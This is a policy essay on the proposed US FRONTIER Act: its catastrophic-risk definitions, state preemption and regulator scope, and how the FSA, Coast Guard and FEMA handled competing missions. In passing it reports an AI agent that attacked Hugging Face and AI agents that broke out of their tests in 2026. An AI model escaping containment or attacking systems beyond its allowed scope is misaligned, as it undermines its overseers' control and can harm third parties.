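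Suppose hackers use a frontier model to write software that shuts down part of a power grid in winter, and more than 50 people die. This meets the bill's definition if the model gave the hackers help they could not have found elsewhere and that help made a material difference. The attack counts even though humans directed it, because the bill covers help with cyber weapons. The June draft, seven weeks earlier, would have excluded such an attack. It listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but not cyber weapons, and it covered cyberattacks only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight.

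The result is less clear if nobody is hurt. Suppose the attack destroys $400 million of equipment, spoils $100 million of food and medicine, and costs businesses $5 billion in lost sales. The total is $5.5 billion, but if a court decided that lost sales were not property, only $500 million would count and the attack would fall below the threshold. The definition concerns risk, so the regulator would not have to wait for an attack. If tests showed that a model could help hackers cause a blackout that killed more than 50 people, the developer would have to manage that risk before anyone had tried it. An emergency order would still require imminent danger.

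The regulator could therefore act in only one of the three cases, which fits the division of labour its sponsors intended. Other bodies could act on the other two under the laws they enforce. The case for a split is weaker if those laws are inadequate or if the same bill removes them.

### How preemption can remove one half of a split

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much broader draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan released in early June. That draft covered fraud, jobs, education and cybersecurity as well as frontier models. It would have established CAISI permanently in law and given it duties that included writing voluntary guidelines on detecting and labelling AI-generated content. It would also have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan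 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

States had adopted fairly modest laws in this area. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while those close to what companies already did had become law. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft came out shortly after Illinois legislators passed a bill on frontier models.

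Some of the state laws at risk in June dealt mainly with concerns other than catastrophe. In a Q&A about the draft, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) named California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which requires larger AI companies to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. Training data summaries can help researchers look for sources of bias, and watermarks can help people recognise deepfakes. The draft would have replaced the first law with reporting by frontier developers and the second with voluntary federal standards.

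The draft would have kept some protections against present-day harms. It left in place state laws that apply to everyone, such as ordinary consumer law, and rules that apply after a model's release. Discrimination by a bank would still have been illegal. DLA Piper's *US Federal* concluded that laws on companion chatbots and commercial chatbots would have remained in force.

But the new federal duties mainly addressed catastrophic risk, while some of the state duties the draft would have removed addressed present-day harms. In the earlier example of a chatbot that treated dialect speakers unfairly, much of the problem came from the model's training. A state that wanted to make developers test for this would probably have had to wait three years, and the draft included no federal test in its place. The law itself would then have led to the neglect of present-day harms, even though no agency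 had moved any staff.

LawAI, a legal research institute, opposed the draft for similar reasons. In a July 2026 commentary, it recommended that Congress reject the bill as it stood, but called a version with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers "an excellent first step". It also noted that in 2025 Obernolte had supported a broader ban on state AI laws, which would have replaced them with almost nothing. Compared with that ban, the June draft offered states and the public much more in return for preemption.

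The July bill narrowed the preemption to state rules for developers on three subjects connected with catastrophic risk: publishing information, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office says the preemption is aimed at closely related state laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The bill explicitly leaves states free to apply general laws, regulate how companies and individuals use AI, protect children and set rules for their own governments' AI. AB 2013 and SB 942 appear to fall largely outside the new clause.

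This mostly removes the threat to work on present-day harms, but if Congress displaces the state laws on frontier models and then underfunds the new Under Secretary, nobody may oversee catastrophic risk properly. The June freeze would have ended after three years, while the July clause has no end date.

The change could also leave a gap at the start. Preemption would apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their plans. The Under Secretary would have up to 180 days to set up a way to report incidents, and outside assessments would not have to begin until a year after the first suitable verifier got its licence. For up to six months, a developer might have neither a duty to report incidents to California nor a federal channel for reporting them. Congress could fix this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement was ready.

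### Objections and the sponsors' reply

Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July version won over some of these opponents. Public Knowledge, which campaigns for consumers' interests in technology, backed it, according to a release from Trahan's office reproduced by Capitol Releases. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, had concerns about the first draft but praised the revised bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in another release from Capitol Releases.

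In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed the changes but criticised the remaining preemption and said the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation. The June draft had included a section protecting AI whistleblowers from retaliation.

On 16 September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Sense Media wrote to the Senate's leaders. Their letter, published by ARI (2026), did not name the FRONTIER Act. The groups wanted any federal law to set binding safety standards, require independent evaluations and leave states free to add stricter rules. They wrote that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". Public Knowledge also signed the letter, so at least one supporter of the FRONTIER Act wants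 states to keep more power.

The sponsors reply that one national standard is better than many state ones, and that they have limited preemption to the subjects the bill regulates. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, called the revised bill a "targeted" alternative to separate standards in 50 states. The sponsors also argue that state laws can burden the wrong companies. AB 2013 applies to developers of any size, including start-ups and open-source developers, most of which the federal thresholds would exempt.

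The reply is more persuasive as an argument against duplicate paperwork than against stricter state standards. Reporting the same incident in several formats and by several deadlines adds little safety, and officials in every state could receive the federal report. But if California required verifiers to examine a developer every month and the federal rule required a report every six months, the developer would face extra costs but could comply with both. States are also a useful backup while the federal office is new. The bill preserves part of this backup by letting state attorneys general sue over federal violations, but a state lawsuit must pause if the federal attorney general brings a case about the same conduct.

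### Would the regulator's remit expand?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, objects that a frontier regulator will expand its scope over time. This is plausible because officials who guard against rare disasters have few results to show Congress, and popular chatbots would regularly give them visible problems to address. Legislators might also give the regulator new tasks after an incident.

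Pressure to give the regulator new tasks began before the bill had passed. After OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's Democratic co-sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models during testing (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Containment is closely connected with catastrophic risk, so these rules would strengthen the regulator's mission more than change it. But a later bill could just as easily add deepfakes or addictive chatbots to its responsibilities.

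After ministers narrowed the British AI Security Institute's remit in 2025, it continued to expand its research on persuasion and on people's emotional attachment to chatbots. This supports Ball's concern that a specialist body won't stay within a narrow subject. However, the institute had no statutory basis, so its minister and managers could change its work as they liked.

Supporters of a separate regulator can reply that a narrow statutory definition limits how far the regulator can expand. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Secretary of Commerce who suspended a chatbot because it flattered users would have to explain in the order how the flattery created an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could challenge that explanation at a department hearing and later ask a court to set aside a final order. The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and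 spending but not lower them, so the regulator could use this power to exempt companies but not to cover more of them.

Some parts of the definition are easier to interpret broadly than others. A regulator might argue that a faulty update sent to millions of users was a "single incident" that seriously injured more than 50 of them. The list of acts would be harder to satisfy, because the update would still have to involve a weapon, one of the listed crimes or "evading control". The last of these is the easiest to interpret broadly, since almost any chatbot that ignores its developer's instructions could be said to evade control, but the regulator would also have to show a risk of mass injury or very large damage.

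The regulator's reach could also grow without any decision by officials. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will be able to train models above the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, and all of them will have to publish reports on their models and disclose incidents. The Under Secretary could prevent this by raising the threshold, but might have little reason to. The duty to report loss of control would also cover many incidents that never threatened anyone's life. Officials could spend much of their time on these incidents even though they could not issue emergency orders about them.

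If developers find ways to build dangerous models with less computing power, the limits that answer Ball's objection would prevent the Under Secretary from covering those models until Congress changed the law. Congress could instead let the regulator lower the computing threshold but keep the list of acts fixed. The regulator could then cover smaller models without gaining any power over biased lending.

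## Protecting two missions: lessons from financial and homeland security agencies

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) and the US Coast Guard each had two protective missions, as a joint AI agency would. In both, one mission took attention or equipment from the other. The FSA concentrated on how firms treated their customers and paid too little attention to whether banks could survive a crisis. The Coast Guard had the opposite problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it sent its boats to guard ports against terrorists and spent fewer hours on rescue and fisheries. Parliament eventually split the FSA, while Congress kept the Coast Guard whole and passed a law to protect its older work.

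### The "twin peaks" proposal

In the mid-1990s Britain had separate regulators for banking, securities and insurance. Michael Taylor, a specialist in financial regulation, thought that changes in the market had made those boundaries obsolete. *Redrawing the regulatory map* (Taylor, 1997) proposed two government commissions instead, one for financial stability and one for consumer protection. He had first set out the idea in a 1995 paper, *Twin Peaks*. Taylor later wrote that before that paper, people who noticed the structure of regulation at all thought it made little practical difference.

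Prudential regulators, who work on stability, check that a bank has enough capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) and enough cash to cover withdrawals. Conduct regulators look for misleading sales and other mistreatment of customers. The two missions can conflict. If a regulator makes a weak bank compensate everyone it misled, the bank may fail, and a regulator that fears this may be lenient.

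Some regulators welcomed the plan, according to The Independent's *Regulators back Taylor's twin-peaks theory*. An official at the Securities and Futures Authority leaned towards it, while accepting that any reform would break up his own organisation. But the Labour government elected in 1997 chose a single regulator for the whole industry. Taylor (2009) compares this rival model with his own in *The Road From “Twin Peaks”*.

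### What the FSA's board discussed before the crisis

The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) failed in October 2008, and the government put £45.5 billion into it to prevent its collapse. *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), a report by the bank's regulator, the FSA, counts the subjects that came before the FSA's board between January 2006 and July 2007.

| Items before the board | Total | Items about the soundness of banks |
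|---|---|---|
| Major topics for discussion | 61 | 1 |
| Items in the chief executive's reports | 110 | 1 |
| Items from the director responsible for the major retail banks | 229 | 5 |

Even the five items in the last row had little to do with whether a bank might fail. Three were about European rules. The other two were about bids by Barclays and RBS for the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, but they covered which country's regulator would be responsible for what, not the risks of the purchase. RBS later led the takeover, which played a significant part in RBS's failure.

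The board had reasons to worry about customers. Firms had mis-sold pensions and mortgage investments, and the near-collapse of the insurer Equitable Life had left the FSA with years of work. One response, an initiative called Treating Customers Fairly, required firms to document how they met its standards. FSA staff had to read the documents and visit the firms.

A single FSA team supervised both a bank's finances and its treatment of customers. The RBS team had just six people in August 2007, according to City AM's *RBS Report*. The FSA concluded that the fairness initiative took up much of the team's time while the risks to banks grew quickly. Its chairman, Adair Turner, wrote that the joint remit created a danger that "attention would switch away from prudential issues in periods of apparent calm".

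### How much the joint remit explains

The board's agendas are good evidence that the FSA neglected the soundness of banks, but they don't show that consumer work was the cause. Board members told the investigators that they had shared the common belief that the financial system had become more stable. That belief would have given them little reason to spend time on the soundness of banks, even if they had had no consumer work to do.

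Some of the misdirected effort was also prudential. In 2006 and 2007, a very large share of the FSA's specialists in bank risk were checking the mathematical models that banks needed under Basel II, a new set of international capital rules. The FSA later judged that this work did not make RBS significantly safer. In 2005, FSA supervisors had considered capping RBS's commercial lending but decided that growth was a matter for the bank's board, a decision they might have reached even with more staff.

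The FSA also rewarded cooperative firms with lighter supervision. It gave RBS this "regulatory dividend" in October 2007, a year before the bank failed. Politicians encouraged this approach. In 2005 Gordon Brown, then chancellor, promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch", and the FSA's chairman reassured the prime minister that only six people supervised HSBC, another very large bank.

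The FSA was judging itself, and blaming its remit was convenient because Parliament had set it. But the agenda counts and the fact that one small team had both jobs don't depend on the FSA's opinion. The joint remit probably made the neglect worse without being its main cause. Experience abroad also suggests that it wasn't the main cause. Australia and the Netherlands had both adopted twin peaks before the crisis. Australia's big banks survived it, but the Dutch government had to nationalise part of ABN AMRO.

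In summer 2007, while the FSA was still a joint agency, its board began spending much more time on the banks, and by 2011 the RBS team had grown to 23. In the earlier example of an agency dividing 100 hours, a frightening event has the same effect. In 2009 the board agreed that, if the FSA survived, it should have separate sub-boards for the two missions. The board postponed the change because an election was coming, and the next government decided to break up the agency instead. As a result, nobody knows whether sub-boards would have been enough.

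### Two regulators, a duty to coordinate and a veto

Two regulators replaced the FSA on 1 April 2013. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how the whole industry treats customers. Both supervise large banks. The FCA also checks the finances of thousands of smaller firms, so it still has two missions for those firms.

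The Financial Services and Markets Act, which Parliament amended in 2012 to create the new system, requires the two regulators to coordinate. Each must consult the other before doing anything that could seriously harm the other's objectives, and must seek information or advice that the other is likely to have. They must also keep a written agreement on how they work together and review it every year. The duty to coordinate applies only to the extent that it is compatible with each regulator's own objectives and the burden is proportionate, so a regulator that found coordination inconvenient could rely on either exception.

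The PRA can also order the FCA not to use certain powers against a firm that both supervise. It can do so only if it believes that the FCA's action could threaten the stability of the financial system, or make a firm fail in a way that would threaten it, and that the order is necessary to prevent this. Suppose the FCA wants a large bank to pay £5 billion in compensation within a month, but the bank can spare only £3 billion. The PRA could block the demand, and the FCA could then propose payment over several years. The FCA has no equivalent power over the PRA, so Parliament decided in advance that financial stability should prevail in an emergency.

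### Failures after the split

Consumer scandals still occurred under the FCA, a conduct regulator with no large banks to keep solvent. London Capital & Finance, which the FCA had authorised, sold risky bonds worth about £237 million to more than 11,000 people and collapsed in January 2019. Elizabeth Gloster, a former judge who investigated the case, concluded in 2020 that the FCA had not supervised the company effectively, partly because staff paid too little attention to its unregulated business, which included the bonds. Customers, meanwhile, took comfort from the FCA's authorisation of the company.

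An AI regulator could make the same mistake. If it oversaw frontier models but not the products companies build on them, its staff might ignore product complaints that revealed a fault in the underlying model.

Other failures affected both missions. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' records to a new computer system, and many people could not get into their accounts. The FCA was concerned about the customers and the PRA about the bank's ability to keep operating. They investigated together and fined TSB a total of £48.65 million in December 2022. The case shows that two regulators can coordinate, although these two took more than four years to issue the fines.

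Prudential supervision has a better record. In the decade after the split, no British bank needed a government rescue on the scale of RBS's. The PRA's narrower focus may have helped, but so did much stricter international capital rules, which a joint agency could also have enforced. The FSA estimated that RBS had a capital ratio of about 2 percent at the end of 2007 under the later definition of capital, when the new rules would have required at least 9.5 percent.

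### What "Crisis Bureaucracy" predicts

In the United States, a security mission displaced older work. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, largely from existing agencies. President George W. Bush at first opposed a new department. *Crisis Bureaucracy* (Cohen, Cuellar and Weingast, 2006) argues that he changed his mind partly to avoid losing a battle in Congress, but more because he saw a way to pursue domestic policies unrelated to terrorism.

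Cohen and her colleagues argue that when a president gives older agencies security duties and no extra money, those agencies have to take resources from their existing work. A president who dislikes that work can therefore shrink it without asking Congress to repeal the laws behind it. The researchers conclude that homeland security suffered too, and they see similar attempts at control in earlier reorganisations under Franklin Roosevelt and Jimmy Carter.

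In the multitask model, an agency neglects work that politicians still want done, whereas in *Crisis Bureaucracy* the politician wants the work neglected. A government that disliked discrimination law could likewise lead an equality regulator to neglect it by adding the job of testing frontier models without increasing the budget, and the change would look like an expansion of the regulator's role.

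The Coast Guard became the largest agency in the new Department of Homeland Security. Cuellar recounts in *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security* that a bipartisan group of legislators had tried to keep it out because they feared for its environmental and safety work.

### Coast Guard hours after 2001

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Relationship between Resources Used and Results Achieved Needs to Be Clearer* (2004) compares the hours that Coast Guard ships, boats and aircraft spent on each mission before the attacks and in the 2003 budget year. Hours on port security rose more than twelvefold. Among the older missions, hours on search and rescue fell by 22 percent and on domestic fisheries by 26 percent.

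The Coast Guard's older missions lost hours even though its budget had grown by 32 percent after inflation and its staff by 9 percent, which is not quite what *Crisis Bureaucracy* predicts. The shift also began straight after the attacks, before the Coast Guard joined the new department, so the reorganisation cannot have started it.

The effect on the public is less clear. In 2003 the Coast Guard still saved over 87 percent of mariners in distress, against a target of 85 percent, and about 97 percent of the fishing crews it checked were following the rules. Officials credited better technology, intelligence and tactics, but GAO found they had little data to support this explanation. Two years may also have been too short for weaker enforcement to change how people fished.

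Hours are an imperfect measure as well. They leave out most of the effort on marine safety and pollution, which needs few ships or aircraft. They also omit the many hours that search and rescue crews spend on watch at their stations, as the DHS Office of Inspector General's *FY 2003 Mission Performance* (2004) points out. In the blog post *Giving More Than 100%*, Hill objected that the figures treat cutters, small boats and aircraft as interchangeable.

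The older missions later recovered. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Annual Review of the United States Coast Guard's Mission Performance (FY 2011)* (2012) gives hours for 2011 and the change since before the attacks, so readers can calculate the earlier totals.

| Missions | Yearly hours before the attacks | Hours in 2011 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland security | About 186,000 | 355,586 | +91% |
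| Other missions | About 298,000 | 328,008 | +10% |
| Other missions as a share of all hours | About 62% | 48% | |

Whether the Coast Guard neglected its older missions therefore depends on the measure. Those missions received more hours than before the attacks but a much smaller share of the total. The number of hours matters more to people who need rescue, but the share better indicates what the agency's leaders were thinking about.

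### Section 888 and its yearly reviews

Section 888 of the Homeland Security Act was meant to protect the older missions. The version in the U.S. Code's *Preserving Coast Guard mission performance* (2013) contains five main safeguards:

- The Coast Guard stays a distinct body, and its capability to perform its missions must remain intact, "without significant reduction".
- The department may not divert its missions, ships or aircraft to the lasting use of another agency, apart from loans that leave its capability unharmed.
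- The secretary of homeland security may not substantially reduce its missions unless Congress passes a new law. The secretary can waive this ban for up to 90 days by certifying to Congress that there is a "clear, compelling, and immediate need".
- The commandant, who leads the Coast Guard, reports directly to the secretary.
- The department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, reviews the performance of every mission each year, with particular emphasis on those outside homeland security.

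The yearly reviews cannot show whether the law worked. They recorded the recovery in hours, but the Coast Guard's bigger budget or events such as the Deepwater Horizon spill could also explain it. Hours spent on marine pollution rose almost tenfold in 2010, the year of the spill, from 2,949 to 29,039, then fell to 4,682 the next year. The inspector general also did not verify the Coast Guard's figures. At most, the reviews are evidence against a lasting fall in the older missions' total hours.

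In 2014 the U.S. Congress repealed the requirement for a yearly review, which was meant to stop the Coast Guard from neglecting its duties. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *DHS OIG Mandates Revision Act of 2014* (2014) explains that the reviews added nothing to the Coast Guard's own reports and made no recommendations. That was true of the 2011 review, though the one for 2003 had urged the department to replace ageing ships and aircraft faster. The reviews also added to the inspector general's required work, which took up about 70 percent of the office's workload, compared with 30 percent at a typical watchdog.

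The other four safeguards are still law. Since 2018, the U.S. Code's *Annual performance report* (2018) has also required the commandant to publish a yearly update on mission performance, but the Coast Guard writes that update itself.

The next large shift came when migration by sea from Haiti and Cuba surged. GAO's *Actions Needed to Improve Maritime Interdictions* (2026) found that the Coast Guard had moved ships and aircraft from other missions, including drug interdiction, and that those missions suffered. Between the 2021 and 2023 budget years, hours spent on migrant interdiction rose by 66 percent while hours spent on drug interdiction fell by 62 percent, according to Military Times' *Coast Guard hurt drug interdiction by focusing on migrants, GAO says* (2026). Drug seizures fell from 218 to 112. Smugglers had also become better at evading patrols, and the Coast Guard had missed its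 main drug target every year since 2015, so the surge was not the only cause.

Someone who looked only at group totals in the original yearly review might have missed this shift. Section 888 put drugs and migrants in the same group, homeland security, although in 2003 GAO had described both as traditional missions. If the 2011 hours had changed by the same percentages, drug patrols would have lost about 45,500 hours and migrant patrols would have gained about 47,700, so total homeland security hours would have risen by only 0.6 percent.

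The surge began in August 2022 and was still going on in November 2025, far longer than the 90 days a waiver allows. It did not necessarily break the law, because section 888 does not define a substantial reduction or set a minimum number of hours. The Coast Guard has also denied that newer work causes any harm, saying in *Coast Guard Pushes Back As Flight Data Sparks Scrutiny* (2026) that its aircraft had made 886 flights to transport migrants without delaying any search and rescue. There is no longer a yearly outside review that could check this claim.

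### FEMA before Hurricane Katrina

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) joined the new Department of Homeland Security in 2003 without a rule like section 888. When Bush proposed the department, The Nation's *Bush's New Dept* warned that FEMA spent most of its resources on hurricanes and floods, not terrorist attacks. The Mercatus Center, a research group, later noted that the merger put extra layers of bureaucracy above the agency.

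The Department of Homeland Security's preparations focused heavily on terrorism. Of its 15 national planning scenarios, 12 involved attacks and only one involved a hurricane. In July 2005, GAO reported that almost three quarters of the department's grant money for emergency workers that year went to programmes explicitly focused on terrorism. In 2004, FEMA and Louisiana officials had rehearsed their response to a hurricane flooding New Orleans, but a shortage of money delayed the follow-up work, and the plans were still unfinished when Katrina struck in August 2005.

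Some of that spending would have helped in any disaster, since a radio bought for a terrorist attack also works in a flood. Katrina also exposed failures that had little to do with the merger. Levees broke, the city ordered a full evacuation late, and FEMA's director had little disaster experience before he joined the agency. There is strong evidence that preparing for terrorism displaced preparation for natural disasters in plans and grants. The evidence that this led to the deaths in New Orleans is weaker, because better planning might not have prevented some of them.

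Congress gave FEMA its own version of section 888 in 2006. No one may divert FEMA's assets or missions to another part of the Department of Homeland Security if this reduces FEMA's capability. Legal Planet's *Noem’s Disastrous Reign at FEMA* (2026) argues that Kristi Noem ignored that protection as the department's secretary. Among other things, she demanded to personally review every payment over $100,000, which covered much of FEMA's work. A lawyer for the department could reply that delaying a payment does not divert assets or missions. Rules against moving staff and equipment do little to stop a department head from delaying their work.

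### Separate duties and separate heads

These cases suggest six safeguards for an AI agency with both missions, and some would also work between two agencies. The most basic is to write each mission into law as a separate duty. Ministers then cannot drop either one by press release, as the British government did when it removed bias from its AI institute's work. The FSA had no separate statutory objective for financial stability until 2010, which made it easier to treat stability as secondary.

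A vague duty gives little protection, though, as the Coast Guard's experience with "substantially" shows. An AI law could instead specify the work required. For example, it might require the agency to publish whether it had tested each new frontier model for discrimination and deception as well as for help with weapons, and to explain any omissions. Officials could still meet such a duty with superficial tests, so someone outside the agency would have to judge the quality of the tests.

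Separate heads would give each mission a senior person whose reputation depended on it. At the UK's Financial Services Authority, one director reported to the board on both the soundness of the major banks and their treatment of customers, and chose to report almost entirely on customer treatment. A joint AI agency could have two deputy directors, each with a seat on the board and the right to address the legislature without the director's permission. The Coast Guard commandant's direct access to the secretary of homeland security is a weaker protection, because it doesn't help when the secretary wants to change the service's priorities.

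Having two deputies would also create two sets of staff who may stop talking to each other, the problem Carrigan found in divided agencies. They would also compete for the same engineers. Unless the law specified who settles that competition, the more forceful deputy would win it.

### Protected budgets and published hours

A protected budget limits how much time the agency can shift from one mission to the other. In the hundred-hour example, the time for catastrophic risk ranged from 20 to 80 hours as the relative credit for that work changed. If the law reserves 35 hours for each mission, the range narrows to 35 to 65 hours, which still leaves the agency some room to respond to events.

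These protections make an agency less flexible in an emergency. Section 888 offers a reasonable model for an exception, a 90-day waiver with written reasons to the legislature, provided that only the legislature can extend it. A protected budget also fails if the agency cannot fill the posts it pays for, which is a danger for a body that recruits as slowly as the EU AI Office. Managers can also relabel work. Research on how chatbots persuade people could count towards either mission, so a manager who had spent too little on one could reclassify the research to make up the shortfall.

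Publishing staff hours makes it easier to spot when an agency relabels its work. Staff at an AI agency would need to record their time under narrow subjects, such as hiring discrimination, deepfakes, biological weapons and loss of control, with a separate entry for work that serves both missions. Reporting only one total for each mission could hide changes within it, just as broad totals could have hidden the fall in drug patrols. For example, the agency could stop working on discrimination, move the same staff to deepfakes, and report no change in its work on present-day harms.

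An independent reviewer should check a sample of the records, which the Coast Guard's inspector general did not do. The agency should also publish what it achieved in those hours, because hours alone don't measure results. Coast Guard search and rescue kept its success rate with 22 percent fewer hours. The agency could disclose that it spent 9,000 hours on biological weapons, for example, while keeping its findings secret.

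### Settling conflicts and sharing information

The PRA's veto is a way to resolve conflicts, and it works because it applies only when stability is at stake. An AI agency would face a similar conflict if its consumer staff wanted to warn the public about a faulty chatbot, but the warning would also reveal how to make the model help with a weapon. The deputy for catastrophic risk could be allowed to delay the warning for 30 days by giving written reasons, which the agency would publish once the developer had fixed the fault.

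Giving only one deputy a veto may be wrong for AI. Suppose the catastrophic-risk staff told developers to refuse biology questions from users of certain nationalities. This could be unlawful discrimination, and would cut off many legitimate scientists. The deputy for present-day harms should be able to suspend that order too, unless the danger is immediate. If both deputies object to each other's plans, an outsider such as a judge or a minister would have to decide quickly. A veto can also do damage without being used, because officials may stop proposing actions they expect a colleague to block.

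A joint agency needs a duty to share information internally, just as two separate agencies need one between them. The FSA had specialist teams that followed trends across the industry, but little of what they learned reached the people supervising individual banks. With better information, supervisors might have seen earlier how exposed RBS was compared with other banks. In 2026, GAO found a milder version of this problem in the task force that coordinates the Coast Guard and about ten partners. The task force followed most good practices for working together but did not fully share lessons from past operations.

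Britain's duty relies on each regulator to ask for information, so it has the same weakness as any system of sharing on request. An AI law could instead require staff to send every incident report to the teams for both missions within a fixed time. Some staff working on present-day harms would need security clearance, and both teams would need people with time to read the reports.

### Where the analogies break down

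Banks fail and hurricanes strike often enough for agencies to learn from them. Britain rebuilt its financial supervision after the 2008 crisis, and Congress rewrote FEMA's law the year after Katrina. But an AI catastrophe might happen only once, or do so much damage that reform afterwards would be of little use. None of the six devices has been tested on a danger like that.

The FSA also had far better evidence than an AI agency would. It had a long history of bank failures to study and figures for each bank's capital, yet it did not rate any of the largest British banks as high risk until May 2008. Loss of control has no agreed equivalent of a capital ratio. A long period without a disaster could reassure an AI agency in the same way, and the agency would have less evidence to show that it was wrong.

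In other respects, an AI agency would have an easier job. A Coast Guard cutter looking for migrants off Florida cannot also chase drug smugglers in the Pacific, but a single test of a model's safeguards can sometimes serve both missions. Most of the tens of thousands of firms the FSA supervised could never have caused a financial crisis, whereas the companies that matter most for catastrophic AI risk also make many of the chatbots people complain about.

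The analogies to financial and homeland security agencies are a better guide for present-day harms, which happen often enough for an agency to measure its results and correct its mistakes. For catastrophic risk, the closest substitute for that experience is near misses, such as the AI agents that broke out of their tests in 2026. Legislators could tie the protected budget to near misses, so that a set number of serious escapes in a year automatically triggered funding for more staff. The agency could then add staff before a disaster without taking them from its work on discrimination.
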